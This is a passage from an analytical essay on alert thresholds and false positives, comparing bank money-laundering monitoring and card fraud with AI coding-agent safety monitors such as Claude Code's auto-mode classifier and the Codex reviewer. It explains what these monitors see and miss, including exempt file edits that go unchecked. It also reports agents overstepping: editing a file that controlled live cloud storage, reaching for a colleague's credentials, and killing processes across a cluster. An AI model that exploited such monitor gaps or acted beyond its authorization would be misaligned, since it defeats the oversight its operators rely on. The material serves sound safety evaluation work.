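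But a high false discovery rate doesn't by itself show that the threshold is too low, because even an accurate monitor can have one when the base rate is low. The rate also leaves out every customer who never triggered an alert, so it doesn't measure misses. U.S. Bank's SAR rate was much higher than the averages above, yet the government sued it partly over limits it had put on its alerts.

The false positives may also have a cause that no threshold can fix. Monitoring software searches for patterns in one bank's transactions, but the evidence of a crime may be spread across several banks. A higher threshold would then reduce the number of alerts without making the software any better at recognising laundering. By comparison, Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of the alerts that customer-facing bank employees raise by hand lead to a report. These employees have often met the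 customer and can check whether a payment makes sense before they raise the alert.

Regulators may also want more alerts than the bank does. Baer told the Senate that if a rule for payments above $1,000 produces few alerts, examiners may tell the bank to lower the limit to $250 or even zero. The consultancy Protiviti (2023) advises banks not to tune their systems by the ratio of alerts to SARs alone, but also to consider how many known warning signs their rules cover and how little criticism they receive from auditors and regulators. Coverage is a sensible addition, but a lack of criticism mainly shows that the examiners are satisfied.

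To set a threshold, a bank needs to know how many of the alerts close to it lead to reports. Suppose 1,000 alerts lead to 50 reports, and raising the threshold would remove the 400 alerts with the lowest scores. If those 400 led to only one report, the bank would avoid 40% of the reviews and lose 2% of the reports. If they led to 20, it would lose 40% of the reports. The false positive rate before the change is 95% in both cases. To decide whether to lower the threshold instead, the bank would have to investigate a sample of customers who scored just below it, and the published percentages do not include those customers.

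## What a mistaken block costs and where the threshold should lie

A false alert costs a bank perhaps $42 of an investigator's time, by the estimate above. A mistaken block can waste a few cents or a whole night of an agent's work, depending mostly on what the software does next. An owner who knows the cost of a mistaken block and the loss from a harmful action that gets through can calculate how suspicious an action should be before the monitor blocks it.

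### From a retry to a monitor switched off

The mildest consequence of a mistaken block is a retry. The agent reads the refusal and proposes a different action, which takes seconds and a little computing. Anthropic describes this as the usual result of a false positive in Claude Code. The second approach may be slower or give a worse result, though, and the user may never hear about the first.

Monitoring also slows the agent down and uses extra computing. Anthropic's classifier uses a few extra tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on each action it checks, and in August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging customers on four of its plans for these tokens. A Codex user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, that the reviewer agent accounted for far more of a month's 12,092 turns than the models the user's team had chosen.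 The user asked whether the reviewer could be disabled, and one reply suggested disabling it or loosening the policies. A single complaint doesn't show what is typical. A check also takes about as much computing whether the verdict is right or wrong, so a mistaken block adds only the check on the agent's next attempt.

Interrupting the user does more harm. The user has to read the request, remember what the agent was doing and decide, and people who answer many such requests read them less carefully. Meanwhile the agent waits, possibly all night. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If a mistaken block had stopped it at 10:30 with a question, most of that work would have waited until the engineer woke up. If the block had ended the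 session, the engineer would also have had to restart the job.

The harm from interruptions is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. But the engineers who adopt auto mode may already be those who rely on agents most.

A mistaken block probably costs the most when it leads the user to turn the monitor off. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode where the sandbox blocks nothing. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the average harm costs $5,000 and the monitor catches 83% of harmful actions. The monitor then prevents about 42 cents of loss per action, so a user who turns it off for the next 1,000 actions loses about $415 of protection. If one mistaken block in 100 leads a user to do this, it adds about $4 to the average cost of a mistaken block, much more than the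 cost of a retry.

### Continuing after a refusal

Claude Code normally lets the agent carry on after a refusal, a design Anthropic calls "deny-and-continue". If every refusal ended the session instead, mistaken blocks would end more than half of all sessions with 200 checked actions, assuming the mistakes are independent. Anthropic says it chose the design because such interruptions would make long tasks impractical even with an accurate classifier.

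In OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. If users had approved actions by hand, all 720 would have interrupted them, which is 240 times as many interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar factor of roughly 200 for Codex in general.

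Suppose every refusal leads to a retry that costs 5 cents, and interrupting the user costs another $5. If 3 in 7 refusals lead to an interruption, the average refusal costs about $2.19. If only 1 in 7 did, the average would fall to 76 cents. Halving the cost of a retry would save less than 3 cents. An owner who wants to reduce the cost of mistaken blocks should therefore try to help the agent continue without the user.

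Finding an acceptable solution may be harder after a mistaken refusal than after a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex finds one after more than half of refusals, but they don't report mistaken refusals separately. If a user did want the old branches on the server deleted, there is no safer way to delete them, so the agent can only ask. The share of mistaken refusals that lead to an interruption could easily be higher than 3 in 7.

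Both products also stop an agent after repeated refusals, but they count refusals differently, which matters for long jobs. Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals applies to the whole session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 5,000 checked actions would average twenty mistaken blocks, and an unattended session would then end even if the agent had done nothing wrong. According to OpenAI, Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Old refusals drop out of the second count, so a long job can reach that limit only if refusals come close together.

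Codex also distinguishes refusals from timeouts. When a review times out, the software tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe, so the agent has less reason to abandon a good approach. If many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends that owners first change the sandbox, for example by adding a folder for temporary files or allowing one specific test command. Those actions then no longer need review, so the reviewer can't block them by mistake.

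### The threshold that minimises cost

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, c the cost of a mistaken block and L the loss from a harmful action that gets through. If the monitor allows the action, the expected cost is pL. If it blocks the action, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, because a block is a mistake only when the action is harmless. Blocking is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which gives the rule:

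block when p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a mistaken block costs $0.50 and a missed harm costs $5,000. The threshold is then 0.50 / 5,000.50, or about 0.01%, so the monitor should block any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If a mistaken block instead ends an overnight job worth $50, the threshold is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. That is about a hundred times higher, although the action and the possible harm are the same. This is uncomfortable because nobody is watching an overnight job, and harm may go unnoticed for hours. It would usually be better to design the job to continue after a blocked action than to raise the threshold.

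The same rule can be used to compare two versions of a monitor that answers only yes or no. The owner should accept the stricter version if it makes fewer than L/c extra mistaken blocks for each extra harmful action it catches. This limit is 10,000 in the first example and 100 in the second.

L also differs between actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster). The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. This would have cost far more than losing some old branches. If a block costs 50 cents, the threshold is 0.0001% for a loss of $500,000 and about 1% for a loss of $50.

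An owner could give these costs to a language model and let it decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* with four models that reviewed patches (proposed code changes). Each model estimated the probability that a patch would fail its tests, then accepted or rejected it. One prompt gave both kinds of mistake the same cost. Another made accepting a bad patch ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, which puts the threshold for rejection at 1/11, or about 9%.

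The evidence about each patch was the same in both prompts, so the estimated probability should not have changed, but it moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the four models, this clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. With the second prompt, every model's decisions led to greater losses than rejecting all the patches would have. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 9% threshold in ordinary code, which reduced all four models' losses. It seems safer to ask a monitor only for the probability and apply the costs afterwards.

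Even then, the code accepted at most 2.25% of the patches, and the losses were no lower than if it had rejected everything. Half of the patches in the test were bad, a far higher share than among agent actions, but an agent monitor could have the same problem with a threshold of 0.01%. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the average action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is ten times the threshold. Anthropic's classifier misses some harmful actions, so about 0.017% of the actions it allows would be harmful, which is still above the threshold, and the rule, taken literally, would block everything.

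One explanation is that $5,000 is too high for the average harmful action. Another is that c rises above 50 cents as the monitor blocks more actions. A block costs little while the agent can still do most of its work, but if the monitor refused every action, the agent would be useless and the user would turn the monitor off. The rule is therefore reliable for one decision at a time, with the others held fixed. An owner who applies it to a whole monitor should let c rise with the number of blocks.

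### When the loss falls on someone else

The calculation so far assumes that one party bears the consequences of both kinds of mistake, but an agent's operator often doesn't. If an engineer's agent shuts down a shared cluster, colleagues lose their training jobs, while the engineer may lose only an afternoon and some goodwill.

Suppose the operator bears a tenth of the $5,000 loss, or $500. If a block costs 50 cents, the operator's preferred threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. An action with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm has an expected cost of $2.50 in total but only 25 cents to the operator, so the operator lets it through.

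| Cost of a mistaken block | Threshold if the operator bears all of a $5,000 loss | Threshold if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| $50 | 1% | 9% |

The increase is almost exactly tenfold whenever c is small compared with the operator's share of the loss.

A security team that gets blamed for leaks but loses no time when an agent stalls will instead prefer too low a threshold. If the team bears the whole loss from a leak but only a tenth of the cost of mistaken blocks, its preferred threshold falls from 0.01% to 0.001%. A company's monitor may therefore be too loose if engineers choose the settings and too strict if the security team does.

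### Wrongly declined card payments

Card fraud detection systems make the same two mistakes, and there is some data on what each costs. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) covers 1.85 million transactions at the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's own system wrongly flagged 289,124 of them as fraud, at an estimated cost to the bank of €319,422, or about €1.10 each. It missed 4,741 frauds, which cost €125,138, or about €26 each. The mistaken flags cost the bank about two and a half times as much in total as the missed frauds because there were so many more of them.

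Wedge and colleagues arrived at the €1.10 by assuming that half of the declined purchases would never go through on the bank's card and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on those. They did not count customers who stopped using the card. Every card in the test had at least one case of fraud, so the balance between the two costs would differ for ordinary cards.

Their attempt to improve on the bank's system shows why an owner should not simply minimise mistaken blocks. Their first model made only 53,592 mistaken declines, but it missed larger frauds, and the total cost rose from €444,560 to €678,283. When they multiplied each transaction's fraud score by its amount before applying a threshold, mistaken declines rose to 133,254, still less than half the bank's number, and the total cost fell to €255,066. An agent monitor could use the same method if it had a rough estimate of what each action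 could destroy.

Merchants probably lose more than the bank does from a wrong decline. The assumptions behind the €319,422 imply that about €18 million of purchases did not go through on BBVA's cards. Some of those customers presumably paid another way, but merchants lost the whole profit on the rest.

Estimates for the wider market are less reliable. Wedge and colleagues cite one from the research firm Javelin, which put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference in losses, since a merchant that loses a sale still has the goods. *Declined card transactions* puts declined online card payments in Europe at €60 billion a year, but that total includes payments that the bank was right to decline.

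Merchants also bear much of the cost of missed fraud. In 2023, they absorbed 49.9% of the fraud losses on US debit cards from the larger issuers, while issuers absorbed 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. The issuers' share was 59.8% in 2011.

These figures give a rough estimate of the threshold an issuer would prefer. The average online purchase was $63.96, and an issuer subject to the federal fee cap earned about $0.23 on a transaction. If the issuer bears 28.3% of the fraud loss, it loses about $18 by approving a fraudulent purchase of that size, so its threshold is about 1.3%. If it bore the whole loss, the threshold would be about 0.4%. But if the cost of a wrong decline also included the merchant's lost profit, say 10% of the price, the best threshold for everyone together would be about 9%. On these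 assumptions, issuers decline too many payments, even though most of the fraud loss falls on others.

Actual decline rates fit this better than the simple prediction that a monitor will be looser when others bear the losses. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (2020) reports that banks accept about 96% of card payments in shops but only 84% of those online, although online merchants usually have to repay the bank for fraud. It attributes the gap to banks' worry that cardholders who suffer fraud will stop using the card. Fraud is also more common online. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, put online debit card fraud in 2023 at more than $19 per $10,000 spent, compared with $14.20 or $5.10 in shops, depending on the type of card network.

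The Microsoft paper also describes a delayed effect of missed fraud. When a merchant sends banks many fraudulent payments, the banks begin to decline more payments from its honest customers. Similarly, a company that reacts to one serious agent incident by making its monitor much stricter could block more legitimate actions.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

The cost rule requires values for L and c and a probability that is reliable when it is very low. Few owners of agent monitors have all three. Those who don't can instead set a limit on false alarms and catch as many harmful actions as possible within it. Gao gives both versions of the problem and uses the false-alarm limit, because the experiments did not measure what a false review or block would cost.

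An owner needs a good sample of harmless sessions to set a budget for mistaken blocks, but doesn't need to estimate the base rate. Suppose the owner wants mistaken blocks in no more than 5% of sessions with 200 checked actions. If mistakes are independent, the false positive rate has to be about 0.026% per action, roughly a fifteenth of Anthropic's. If the owner cares only about interruptions, and 3 in 7 refusals lead to one, the rate can be about 0.06%. A design that lets the agent continue after a block therefore allows a lower threshold.

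A budget is most useful when the real limit is a person's time or patience. The fifth mistaken interruption in an evening probably does more damage than the first, because it may make the user turn the monitor off, and a constant value of c doesn't account for this. The cost rule is better when the stakes vary widely and someone can estimate them, for example from the amount of a payment or the number of machines a command would shut down. An owner can also combine the two, with a budget for routine actions and a much lower threshold for the few that could cause very large losses.

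A false-alarm budget alone doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. One monitor that Gao tested ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. An owner should therefore also set a minimum detection rate. In their first test, Wedge and colleagues set a minimum detection rate first, requiring the model to catch at least 89% of frauds, and then chose the threshold with the fewest false alarms per fraud caught.

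An average can also hide the fact that one group of users gets most of the mistaken blocks. If infrastructure engineers run 10% of a company's checked actions but receive nearly all of its mistaken blocks, a company-wide rate of 0.4% means a rate of almost 4% for them. Gao suggests applying the limit to the worst-affected group, though this requires enough harmless sessions from each group to measure its rate.

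Any budget the owner chooses implies a price for harm. Suppose a slightly larger budget would produce 200 more mistaken blocks, each costing $2, and stop one more harmful action. An owner who refuses the increase is treating that harm as costing less than $400.

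## How two-stage monitors reduce mistaken blocks

A two-stage monitor, in which a slow, careful check reviews the actions that a fast check flags, can reduce mistaken blocks without raising the blocking threshold for every action. Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode this way. In its tests, the careful check removed about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but also about 11% of the correct ones.

### The steps in Claude Code's auto mode

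Neither stage checks the exempt actions described earlier, such as file searches and edits inside the project folder. Every other action goes first to a fast filter, a language model that answers yes or no on whether to block it, without reasoning. The model is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.

If the first check flags an action, the same model receives the same text again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before answering. Claude Code blocks the action only if the model still objects. The two inputs are almost identical, so the second run can reuse most of the computation from the first. The second check sees only flagged actions, so it can clear them but can't block an action that the first check allowed.

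Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and left out the outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping. When it instead removed the user's messages and kept only the agent's commands, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

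Anthropic tested the filter alone and the two checks together on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

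### Whether the trade is worth it

In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the filter and the careful check together block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. The filter alone blocks 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the careful check therefore prevents about 780 mistaken blocks for each additional harmful action it lets through.

By the cost rule in the previous section, this is a good trade if the average harm costs less than 780 mistaken blocks. At 50 cents per block, that is about $390, so an owner who expects an average harm of $5,000 should in theory use the filter alone. But with the filter alone, a session of 200 checked actions would have 17 mistaken blocks on average. If the blocks were independent, about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of twenty refusals, and many users would presumably turn the monitor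 off. If that raised the average cost of a mistaken block above about $6.40, the careful check would be worth having even at $5,000 per harm. An owner could also use the filter alone for the few actions that could cause very large losses, and add the careful check for all others.

The size of the loss is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real cases. A miss rate of 17% means 9 of them were missed, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The careful check apparently added five or six misses. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and compare designs, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

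In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The classifier may also treat a user's approval of a similar action earlier as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to prevent these mistakes, but every change did more harm than good. Mistakes about consent may partly explain why careful reasoning adds misses, since a model that looks for reasons to allow an action will sometimes accept a bad one.

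### What the 0.4% includes

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls include the reads, searches and project edits that are exempt from the classifier. If these made up half the calls, the false positive rate among checked actions would be 0.8%. A few of the 40 or so blocks may also have been correct, but if 1 in 1,000 calls warranted a block, this would lower the rate across all 10,000 calls only from 0.4% to about 0.3%.

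A new customer may see more mistaken blocks than Anthropic's staff did. By default, only the project folder and the servers already linked to it count as trusted. Anthropic's configuration reference says the classifier will block routine work, such as sending code to the customer's own repositories or writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists these as trusted. Anthropic's page on permission modes says Claude Code also denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it, for instance because the check timed out.

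The published rates also describe an older version. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The 89% catch rate from August is more recent, but it comes from a comparison with human testers that didn't measure mistaken blocks.

### A sandbox as the first stage

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox as its first stage, instead of a fast filter like Claude Code's. Only requests to leave the sandbox go to the reviewer, a language model that reasons briefly. In OpenAI's example, these requests made up 7.2% of all actions, which is close to the 8.5% of harmless actions that Claude Code's filter passes on for careful reasoning.

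The two types of first stage make different mistakes, however. A filter checks each command and may allow a harmful one. A sandbox stops every attempt to reach the network, even one that looks harmless, but it doesn't check actions that stay inside it, such as deleting a day's unsaved work.

The reviewer's 99.1% approval rate, mentioned earlier, covers only requests that users had approved by hand. Trębacz and colleagues give a rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those inside the sandbox. The reviewer therefore refuses 0.9% of the first group and 0.07% of the second. Anthropic's 0.4% lies between these figures, so they don't show which product makes fewer mistaken blocks. The rates would be hard to compare even if both companies counted only checked actions, because Claude Code's classifier would be judging many local commands that Codex runs in its sandbox without review.

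OpenAI measured misses on synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped through unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions had led the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, that figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Some of these misses may therefore be labeling errors.

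Both companies have also had testers try to mislead their monitors, and the testers sometimes succeeded. Neither company presents its monitor as a guarantee.

### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent in auto mode 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs, deleting old branches or restarting a faulty service. Each test environment contained the items the user meant and similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item outside the request. Auto mode missed 115 of these, or 81%, and blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions.

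The classifier never saw 51 of the 115 misses. They were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts.

| | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Of the 51 unseen misses, 49 came from one task, deleting old files from cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited a file in the project folder that recorded what was in storage. Reviewing such an edit later through version control helps less if the file controls a live system. How often this matters depends on how many projects keep such files.

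Leaving out the exempt edits lowers the classifier's measured miss rate but raises its false positive rate. More than half of its mistaken blocks came from requests to restart services. The agent often retried a blocked command one service at a time, and each retry counted as another mistaken block. The classifier was also stricter in high-impact environments. Its miss rate fell from 88% in low-impact environments to 75% in high-impact ones, while its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%.

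Auto mode helped only a little in this test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with no permission checks.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a comparison of approval systems, also found a modest benefit. It used a benchmark of 682 programming tasks in which an agent can easily do harm, for example by leaking a password. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44% compared with 57%. But the unguarded agent ran in a simpler program than Claude Code, and this could account for part of either difference. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so their results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

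In a second test, Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands. The command ran a tool that secretly destroyed a file in one task of each pair and a harmless tool in the other. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of the harmless ones. The classifier reads only the text of a request and its commands, so it had little basis for telling the two tasks in a pair apart.

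### Why the figures differ so much

Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4%, while Ji and colleagues found 20% or 32% in the stress test. The harmless actions in the stress test were harder to judge because nearly all of them closely resembled harmful ones, whereas most real tool calls are routine, such as running a program's tests. The stress test also had a high share of harmful actions, but this can't explain the difference by itself, because a false positive rate is calculated from harmless actions only. Ji and colleagues say their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's.

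The choice of scenario can greatly change results. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three AI models continue 100 real coding sessions, each under three scenarios. In one, the user asked questions but never requested a change. In another, the agent's own credentials failed and a colleague's were in a nearby file. In the third, a file the agent needed to edit was locked. The agents overstepped in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the scenario and the model, and the scenario mattered more than the model. Lim and Neo tested agents rather than monitors, but the mix of scenarios will also affect the rates in any monitor test built from them.

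People also disagree about what a user has authorised. Ji and colleagues counted an item as authorised if it matched the ticket number, owner and environment in the request, even when the user had said only that a job "could use attention". Anthropic's classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. A block that correctly follows Anthropic's rules could therefore count as a mistake in the stress test.

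Ji and colleagues used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels changes the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be disputed. This could change the false positive rate considerably, since it is based on only 22 mistaken blocks.

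Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with their benchmark. Its original rules counted some harmless commands as harmful. For example, they counted a text search for the name of a file-copying program as running that program. Correcting such errors lowered the measured harm rate from 22.9% to 19.7% for the unguarded agent and from 16.0% to 14.8% for auto mode, so the apparent benefit of auto mode fell from about 7 percentage points to 5.

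How a test counts exempt actions matters most when people compare products. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace, where its reviewer doesn't check actions. Counting every harm would give the reviewer a very high miss rate, but counting only harms from reviewed actions would leave most of them out. An owner needs the rate for all actions to estimate how much harm to expect, while a developer needs the rate for checked actions to improve the classifier.

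### Stricter settings

Tightening a monitor that already catches nearly all attacks can make it block many more harmless actions. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) tested a staged monitor that applies fixed rules first and sends only difficult cases to a language model. At its default setting, it blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 harmless actions. At its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the harmless actions, or 36%. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, the strictest setting would make about 34,000 extra mistaken blocks for each extra harmful action it caught. The default setting may also block some harmless actions in wider use, since a monitor with a 5% false positive rate would have about an 8% chance of blocking none of 50.

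Stricter settings withhold fewer needed permissions when they apply only to the most dangerous ones. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, studied a classifier that decides which permissions to give an agent before a task begins. The classifier grants a permission only if its confidence that the task requires that permission is high enough. At the strictest setting, 73 of 100 test tasks received every permission they needed, compared with 84 at the loosest.

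Noyan also measured excess permissions, weighted by how dangerous they were. When every permission required a confidence of 0.5, the excess averaged 0.65 points per task and 78% of tasks had the permissions they needed. When the most dangerous permissions required 0.8, the middle group 0.6 and the least dangerous 0.4, the excess fell to 0.53 and 79% of tasks had the permissions they needed. The gain of one task in 100 could easily be chance, but reducing the excess apparently didn't reduce completed work.

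### Better evidence

A monitor with more information can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Wu and colleagues built one, called Caper, that runs each command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to block it. Caper records what changed, which sensitive files the command read and which network addresses it tried to reach. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model flags a mismatch, Caper restores the environment to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

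Without the report of effects, the same language model blocked 62% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Asking a model to predict the effects from the code also reduced harm, but it did not reduce mistaken blocks, which stayed at 62% of the safe twins.

Caper added only about half a second per allowed command to the roughly three seconds that the language model took to decide. But it can't undo anything outside the isolated environment. An email or a payment can't be recalled, so the environment has to cut off or imitate the network. The 1% figure also comes from tasks that suit the method unusually well. On the larger benchmark, Caper blocked 24% of all commands, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many of those blocks were mistaken.

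Anthropic has also given its classifier more information. The classifier now sees which files have unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them, and it checks whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes like these. It did not publish a new false positive rate, so the effect on mistaken blocks is unknown.

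Monitors also make mistakes when their information is out of date. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed its quality checks and decides to publish it, but someone changes the record before it acts. If the data has now failed a check, publishing it would be wrong. If a colleague only added a note, the plan is still fine. A monitor that blocks whenever the record has changed will stop the agent in both cases.

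Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often guards block safe actions, using 16 kinds of operation on a real database. They tested each guard on 1,600 cases in which something had changed but the action was still safe. A guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of them, and one that reacted only to changes in the record the agent had read blocked 80%. The 80% reflects the test's design, because that was the share of harmless changes that affected the record. A third guard checked the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether the data was still valid, and blocked none.

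None of the three guards let an unsafe action through when the test's safety conditions covered the hazard. But the guard that checked conditions missed all five additional hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left out of its rules. An owner who uses such a guard to avoid mistaken blocks has to write down every condition that matters and add new ones as the systems around the agent change.

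## How banks fitted alert thresholds to their staff

Second checks and better information take time and money to build. When a bank has more alerts than its investigators can handle, it is quicker to raise the thresholds until the staff can keep up. U.S. Bank did this for at least five years, and its case is unusually well documented because the bank also tested what it was missing. Wachovia had capped its alerts earlier, and TD Bank later held its compliance budget flat while its business and alerts grew.

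### Alert limits at U.S. Bank

When U.S. Bank began using its monitoring software in 2004, the vendor recommended that the scoring tool produce a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than an alert for every account that reached a fixed risk score. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, some high-risk accounts produced no alert only because other accounts scored higher.

The bank reviewed up to 1,500 of these alerts a month in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, although it had grown. It also ran 22 fixed rules and capped the number of alerts from the six that usually produced the most. Under a "90-day rule", the fixed rules could not raise an alert on an account that had already produced one in the past 90 days, even if the new activity looked worse or the first alert had led to a SAR.

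For several rules on wire transfers, staff chose a few alerts to investigate. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts (some may be duplicates), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as true when it settled criminal charges in 2018.

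The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had 32 according to the Justice Department and 30 according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). By 2007, an employee had noted that the number of rule alerts the bank worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this a risk.

The shortage also kept the bank from adding new kinds of alert. In July 2010, compliance employees proposed a database of subpoenas and other legal demands, so that someone would review the customers involved. They expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The head of the anti-money-laundering program replied that this would not be practical until the bank had the staff, and the bank shelved the idea.

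By then the bank had received a subpoena about Scott Tucker, a payday lender whose companies took in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2012, mostly through U.S. Bank accounts. Neither that subpoena nor later ones led the anti-money-laundering department to investigate. In 2017 a federal court convicted Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering. The proposed database would probably have brought Tucker's accounts to an investigator's attention years earlier, though a review might not have been enough. In 2011 an analyst looked into an alert on an account linked to Tucker's brother, asked the branch for an explanation, and closed the alert without filing a SAR before the branch replied.

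### What the bank found below its limits

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank did below-threshold testing on some of its rules. Investigators reviewed a sample of items that had just missed the cut-off, and the bank counted how many led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). If almost none did, the threshold was probably low enough.

By October 2009, investigators had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them had led to a SAR. That is 36%, although the internal memo reporting the result gave 26%. With only 47 items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 50%. Even 24% is several times the roughly 4% that the Bank Policy Institute's survey implies for large US banks.

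Later tests gave higher rates, and a consultant the bank hired in 2014 also found a lot of unexplained activity below the limits.

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own tests, to October 2009 | 47 items just below the threshold | 17 led to a SAR (36%) |
| Bank's own tests, year to November 2011 | Samples from four rules | 30% to 80% led to a SAR |
| Consultant, fixed rules | 68 accounts below the 2013 limits | 26 had no reasonable explanation (38%) |
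| Consultant, scoring tool | 97 accounts below the limits | 21 had no reasonable explanation (22%) |
| Look-back ordered by the regulator | 24,179 new alerts | 2,121 SARs (9%) |

The look-back, in which the bank re-examined old transactions without the limits, has the lowest rate, partly because it went well beyond the items nearest the cut-off and also covered other failings, such as unmonitored Western Union transfers. The high rates in the bank's own tests therefore do not apply to everything it left unreviewed.

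Some of the look-back's SARs may also have been defensive, since the bank filed them under a regulator's order. The tests from 2009 to 2011 are better evidence in this respect, because the bank's own investigators ran them before any regulator had stepped in, and every SAR added to the work of an overstretched team.

The 90-day rule may have hidden more than the caps did. Looking at just three of the fixed rules, the consultant estimated that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts in 2013, according to FinCEN, or up to 6,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. At 500 alerts a month, the scoring tool produced only about 6,000 a year, productive or not.

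### How the tests ended

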